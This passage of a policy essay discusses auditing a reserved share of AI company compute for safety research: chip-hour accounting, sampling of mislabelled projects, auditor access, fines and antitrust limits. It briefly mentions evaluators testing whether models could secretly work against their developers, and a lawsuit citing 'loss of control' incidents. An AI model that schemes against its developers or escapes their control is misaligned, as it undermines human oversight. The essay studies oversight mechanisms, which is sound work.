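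Before an experiment begins, a company could state which decision the result might change and which executive must respond. For a test of whether a model hides its goals, it could specify what result would delay the release. Researchers would then know that a bad result would have consequences. If a project could not change any decision, they would have to justify its compute on other grounds, such as its value as basic research.

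## Auditing a reserved share and penalising breaches

Naming the executive who must respond to a bad test result helps little if the company never supplies the compute for the test. To find out whether it did, outsiders need records of how the company uses its chips, and someone must check those records. In November 2026, Dean and Larsen described a way to keep them. It was designed to enforce a cap on capability research, but a regulator could also use most of it to enforce a floor on safety research.

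### Accounting for every chip-hour

The company would keep a database with an entry for every job its chips run. Each entry gives the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time, and the person or account responsible. Entries for research jobs also identify the code and the data. If an AI agent launched the job, the entry links to that agent and to any jobs or agents the job launched. An auditor can then trace a job back through a chain of agents to the person who started it.

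Entries for customers' work list the model, the amount of text and whether the company later trains on the result. Some customers don't let the company store their conversations, so the auditor can see how much compute their work took but can't read a transcript to confirm what it was.

The company then converts everything to H100-hours and has to publish its conversion rates. A newer chip may be twice as fast as an H100 at one kind of work and four times as fast at another, so a company could otherwise choose whichever rate suited it.

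Next, AI classifiers and people sort the jobs, counting a job as capability research if it has any capability benefit. The category includes generating and filtering training data, and running the company's own models to help with such work. Dean and Larsen concede that they can't define it precisely. They care less about the exact line than about ensuring that nobody can gain much capability from compute outside the category. The last step is to estimate idle compute, such as spare chips, downtime and new racks not yet in use.

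In their invented example, capability research takes 64 percent of compute. Another 2 percent serves customers but also feeds back into training, bringing the capability total to 66 percent. Other research takes 4 percent, but this could include projects unrelated to safety, so a safety floor would need a finer breakdown.

The company might publish its split every two weeks, with its method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe about 30 of its non-capability projects, drawn at random in proportion to their compute. Because of that weighting, a company gains nothing by breaking one large mislabelled project into many small ones. If f is the fraction of this compute that really goes to capability work, and r is the chance that a reader recognises such a project from its description, then:

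> chance of exposing at least one mislabelled project = 1 − (1 − f × r)^30

| Mislabelled share of non-capability compute | Readers recognise every case | Readers recognise one case in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26% | 3% |
| 5% | 79% | 14% |
| 10% | 96% | 26% |
| 25% | Over 99.9% | 53% |

The sample works well only if r is high, but the company writes the descriptions. An auditor who can open the code behind each sampled project should do much better than a member of the public. Publishing 26 samples a year would also help, though less than the formula suggests, because many projects last for months and would appear in more than one sample.

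Companies probably already track their compute closely to control costs, so Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, consider this kind of measurement fairly feasible. They expect publishing the figures to be harder, because rivals would learn how much compute a company has and how productive its research is. They suggest confidential reports to governments, possibly combined into industry totals. But totals would be useless for enforcing a share, since one company's surplus could hide another's shortfall. Publishing percentages without the absolute amounts seems a reasonable compromise.

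Casper, Bailey and Schreier, in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn that technical ambiguities in counting compute create loopholes in laws that use compute thresholds. They also want accounting standards that don't discourage companies from reducing risk. A cap on capability research could accidentally discourage this if monitoring the experiments counted towards the cap, because the company could then make room for more experiments by monitoring them less.

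### How wrong the figures could be

Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. The loopholes fall into three broad categories: misclassified work, work moved outside the company, and wrong totals. They are especially worried about the first two, because these can happen without anyone intending to deceive. A manager under pressure to stay below a cap may sincerely come to see a doubtful project as safety work. Dean and Larsen therefore want each report to state explicitly that the company isn't misclassifying work or moving it outside the company.

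They think an auditor using additional measures could hold the error to about 6 percent even if the company tried to cheat. If that means 6 percent of all compute, it is accurate enough for the cap they have in mind. A company that reported using 15 percent for capability research might be using 21 percent, but not 64 percent. The same error is too large for a 5 percent safety floor, because a company that reported 5 percent might be doing no safety research at all. If the floor were 25 percent, a company that reported meeting it would be using at least 19 percent for safety research.

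A floor should be easier to audit than a cap. A company under a floor wants credit for its work and will show the auditor each project, whereas one under a cap wants to hide work, so the auditor has to search everything it runs. With a floor, the auditor can concentrate on the projects shown and on the total budget or compute, which may make the error much smaller than in an audit of all the company's computing.

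Executives could still lie, and staff could mislead the executives. Dean and Larsen expect that a legal duty to report the split would prompt a lot of internal checking, because the chief executive and board would want to be sure they weren't signing something false.

### Publishing the reserved work

Regulators would struggle to separate safety research from capability research, partly because the company knows far more about its projects than they do. The AI Futures Project, which credits the idea to Evan Hubinger, proposes instead requiring the company to publish the results of everything it runs on the reserved compute, along with most of the code. This would mostly avoid the need to classify the research.

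Suppose a new training method takes 10 units of compute to discover. It is worth 30 units to a company that keeps it secret and gets ahead, but only 5 if every rival has it too. The company gains 20 units by keeping the method secret but loses 5 under the publication rule, so it has no reason to look for the method on its reserved chips.

The rule depends on prompt publication, because companies release new models every few months and even a head start of that length is valuable. It also deters some companies less than others, since one that gives its models away may not mind sharing its methods. If a company does publish capability research, every rival moves faster, which is the opposite of what the group wants, so the floor would start low.

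Publication also doesn't stop a company from counting work it would have done anyway. The company could publish the results of routine product tests without giving away anything valuable. An auditor would still have to ask, as the court did about Japan's whaling, whether the stated purpose justified the size of the project.

The AI Futures Project acknowledges that the main drawback is that companies would keep their best methods out of the reserved work, because any production code they used there would leak. Safety researchers might then have to test a monitor on an older model with simplified code, and nobody could be sure that the monitor would work on the company's newest model.

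To limit this problem, the group would let companies withhold some code by prior agreement, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask outside auditors for further redactions case by case. The auditors would see the complete records and make sure the redactions didn't hide any capability progress. This would require some of the judgement the rule was meant to avoid, but only for the parts a company wants to withhold. The group recommends a pilot with a floor of roughly 5 to 20 percent, partly to work out these details.

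It also considers a version without publication. Auditors would confirm that the reserved compute went to safety research and estimate how much the company could gain by using any capability insights in its leading models. The regulator would then adjust the floor. Because nothing would be published, researchers could use the company's best code, but the scheme would depend on the auditors' skill and independence.

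### Giving the share away

Under the AI Futures Project's plan, a company could also donate reserved compute to outside safety nonprofits. A donation is easier to verify than internal research because the recipient has its own record of what it received. Most of these nonprofits have no product to improve, so they have less reason than the company to pass off capability research as safety work. Many could also use the compute. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that high compute costs and the pace of development were putting pressure on the researchers who evaluate new models.

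A regulator would have to decide how to value donations. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying to serve its customers. At that margin, free access to its models worth $100 million at customer prices would use only about $15 million of computing. (The company might still lose close to $100 million in sales if it had no capacity to spare.) A rule about compute should therefore count chip-hours rather than the list price.

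A pledge of money can be too vague to audit, and it may not reserve any compute. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation received about a quarter of the company's shares and promised $25 billion for two causes, health and "AI resilience". The second is broad enough to include protecting hospitals and power grids as well as research on the models. The announcement didn't include a split between the causes or a timeline, so nobody could work out a safety share from it. Much of the foundation's wealth is also in stock. If it sells shares to pay for safety grants, OpenAI gives up no compute and can continue its capability research at the same scale. Such grants may do a lot of good, but a company shouldn't be able to count them towards a compute floor.

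Outside researchers usually need the company's permission to study unreleased models. If the company also chooses who receives its donations, researchers who want more donations have a reason to soften their criticism of it. This conflict of interest is worst when a recipient also audits the company.

### Who could check

The AI Futures Project lists several levels of access that auditors might have, and auditors would learn much more about a reserved share at some levels than at others.

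| Auditor's access | What the auditor could check about the share |
|---|---|
| Published information | Whether the company's figures agree with one another |
| Answers to set questions | Whether the company has a plausible explanation |
| The same systems as an employee | Job records, project plans and internal messages |
| A place inside the company | All of those, and what staff say about them |
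| Direct measurement, for example of data-centre networks | Whether the records leave work out |

Direct measurement could expose customers' private data. The group thinks AI systems could do some of the auditing, since the company could wipe their memory afterwards. It suggests that interviews with whistleblowers might even be enough for a domestic rule on customer compute if penalties were harsh.

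Anthropic committed in September 2026 to letting independent evaluators work inside the company. The law firm Holland & Knight notes that Amodei compared them to the federal supervisors stationed in large banks. In October, Anthropic announced that it had given employee-like access to six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. The main difference from banking is that METR is there at Anthropic's invitation, while bank supervisors can order a bank to change and can't be asked to leave.

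Altman promised the same kind of access at OpenAI, but the company gave narrower access. In November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo examines whether models could secretly work against their developers, METR looks at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce reviews OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire analyses models during training. The four organisations can see some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, including source code and training data, but none is tasked with checking how much compute goes to safety.

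The rules on staff interviews would particularly hinder an audit of a reserved share. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts it but isn't on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards exist yet for such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

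Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, as thezvi explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. These terms protect trade secrets and leave Apollo some room to warn readers. But the public learned about the Superalignment team's missing compute from half a dozen current and former employees who spoke to Kahn. An assessor who heard the same story under Apollo's terms couldn't have published it without OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof.

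Employees may hesitate to speak in any case. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it said were violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said publicly that they believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputed their account. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders.

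CNBC also reported that nobody had settled who would pay the evaluators, most of which are nonprofits. The government could certify independent auditors, as it does with the bodies that accredit colleges. Another option is a government agency, though the AI Futures Project notes that Congress might have to create one before it could compel audits.

The companies that signed the White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to a White House statement quoted in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The auditor will examine the safety of the models. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), argue for much broader audits, based on industries that have audited safety for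 longer. If companies are opening their records to an auditor anyway, checking the compute split as well would add fairly little to the cost.

### Whether publicity is enough

An auditor's finding may embarrass a company without changing what it does. One test of this is how American states use the small fee that phone customers pay towards the 911 emergency-call system. Some states have spent part of the money on other things. Under a 2008 law, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator, reports to Congress every year on how states use these fees and names those that divert them.

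Most states haven't diverted their fees, but the FCC listed New York and New Jersey as diverters year after year. After a decade of reports, the FCC found that states had still diverted about $200 million in 2019. Publicity didn't stop the most persistent states. It may have discouraged others, but nobody knows how many would have diverted the money without it.

Federal law also barred states that diverted 911 fees from receiving 911 grants. In 2019 the government awarded about $109 million in these grants to 34 states and two tribal nations, so a state's share would probably have been small compared with what the worst offenders were diverting. Some of the diverted money went to other public safety work, which left room to dispute what counted as diversion. In 2020 Congress told the FCC to define the acceptable uses.

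A phone fee is easier to track than compute because it has its own line on the bill and a known yearly total. But an AI company probably has more to fear from bad publicity than a state legislature does, since researchers who feel misled can move to a rival, while few voters choose a candidate over phone fees. Even so, although the press reported OpenAI's shortfall within days of the Superalignment team's collapse, the team never got the chips reserved for it.

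### Fines and company accounts

Dean and Larsen want companies to report their compute through a channel where false statements are punishable. They would start with California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, which requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. As Chan and colleagues point out, the framework has to cover risks from the company's internal use of its models. The law doesn't require companies to reserve a share of compute for safety research, but if a company put one in its framework and then ignored it, the state's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The company could avoid the penalty by changing its framework, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

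The penalty is also small for companies of this size. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, so one percentage point of its compute cost about $90 million. If it fell one point short of the reserved share for six months and paid $1 million for each of 13 fortnightly reports, it would pay $13 million and save about $90 million. Under the condition that Anderson gave the fisheries workshop, if the company had an even chance of escaping punishment, the penalty would have to exceed $180 million to deter it.

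California has other ways to act against AI companies. It sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro reports that the attorney general cited 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". That case is about how the company and its models behaved. Failing to give safety research its reserved share of compute would be harder to present as a harm to the public.

Financial disclosure carries heavier liability, because investors can sue over false statements and regulators can bring charges. Accountants also already check the numbers. Anthropic's registration statement separates the cost of serving paying customers, $2.38 billion in the first half of 2026, from the rest of its compute spending. But it doesn't disclose how the company divides the rest between training and other research, or how much goes to safety. A company could add a line for safety spending, and its directors would have a strong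 reason to report it accurately.

Securities law protects investors, though, so a false statement generally breaches it only if it is important to them. A company that reported 6 percent for safety and delivered 4 might persuade a court that no investor cared, and some investors might even have preferred the lower figure. This route also misses companies that don't publish accounts, such as OpenAI, which won't list its shares in 2026. Google's accounts cover so much other business that its AI safety spending could easily go unnoticed. A law that directly required companies to report their safety share would avoid these gaps.

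A regulator might prefer to make a company replace missing compute instead of paying a fine. The amount owed should then be a percentage of the company's compute at the time of delivery, because if it were a fixed number of chip-hours, a company with growing compute could give up a smaller share by delivering late. If a company withheld 5 of its 100 units and had 300 units a year later, it would have to supply 15 to give up the same 5%.

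### When rivals agree on a share

Companies could promise one another to reserve a share without waiting for a law, but US antitrust law makes this risky. The Sherman Act bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. For most agreements, courts weigh the benefits to competition against the harms. But they condemn a few kinds, including plain agreements to limit output, without hearing any justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a joint pause in AI development could fall into that group.

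A joint safety floor carries less antitrust risk than a joint pause, but the risk grows with the percentage reserved. A court might see little effect on competition if rivals agreed to reserve 5 percent. But if they privately agreed to the AI Futures Project's two floors, they would leave almost nothing for capability research, which looks much like an agreement to improve their products more slowly.

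According to Holland & Knight, a court would look far more favourably on an agreement to invest jointly in safety research, with each company deciding its own timetable, than on an agreement to slow down together. The firm thinks existing law on joint research only partially protects these joint investment agreements.

A safety motive may not protect companies from antitrust liability. In 1978 the Supreme Court heard the case of an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding and argued that price competition would endanger public safety. The Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead accepts that a court might be more lenient towards an argument based on catastrophic AI risks, but doubts that a company's lawyers would want to spend years finding out while risking triple damages.

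Felstead compares several designs for a pause, and the comparison also applies to a reserved share. A company that sets and publishes its own share takes little antitrust risk, because it has agreed nothing with anyone, but it has no assurance that rivals will do the same. A formal agreement would give that assurance but carry more antitrust risk, because its rules on verification and punishment would be good evidence that the companies had made a deal. Each company could instead sign a separate contract with the same auditor. That is easier to defend than a formal agreement, especially if no company's share depends on what another does, though the assurance is then weaker.

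AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so that they could coordinate a slowdown, Koenig reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026). Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, called the request "moat-digging" and suspected the companies wanted protection from competitors. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes officials of both parties as sceptical that safety work needs an exemption. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any leading AI company with a specific concern. The department can also review a proposed collaboration in advance.

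Under a 2014 policy statement, companies can usually share technical information about cyberattacks. By analogy, AI companies could probably agree on how to count chip-hours and classify projects with little legal risk. Agreeing on the percentage itself would be riskier, because it affects how much each company can sell or develop.

A law setting the minimum would remove most of the antitrust problem, since companies that obey a legal requirement aren't conspiring. Felstead considers legislation the cleanest solution but saw no sign in June 2026 that it was imminent.
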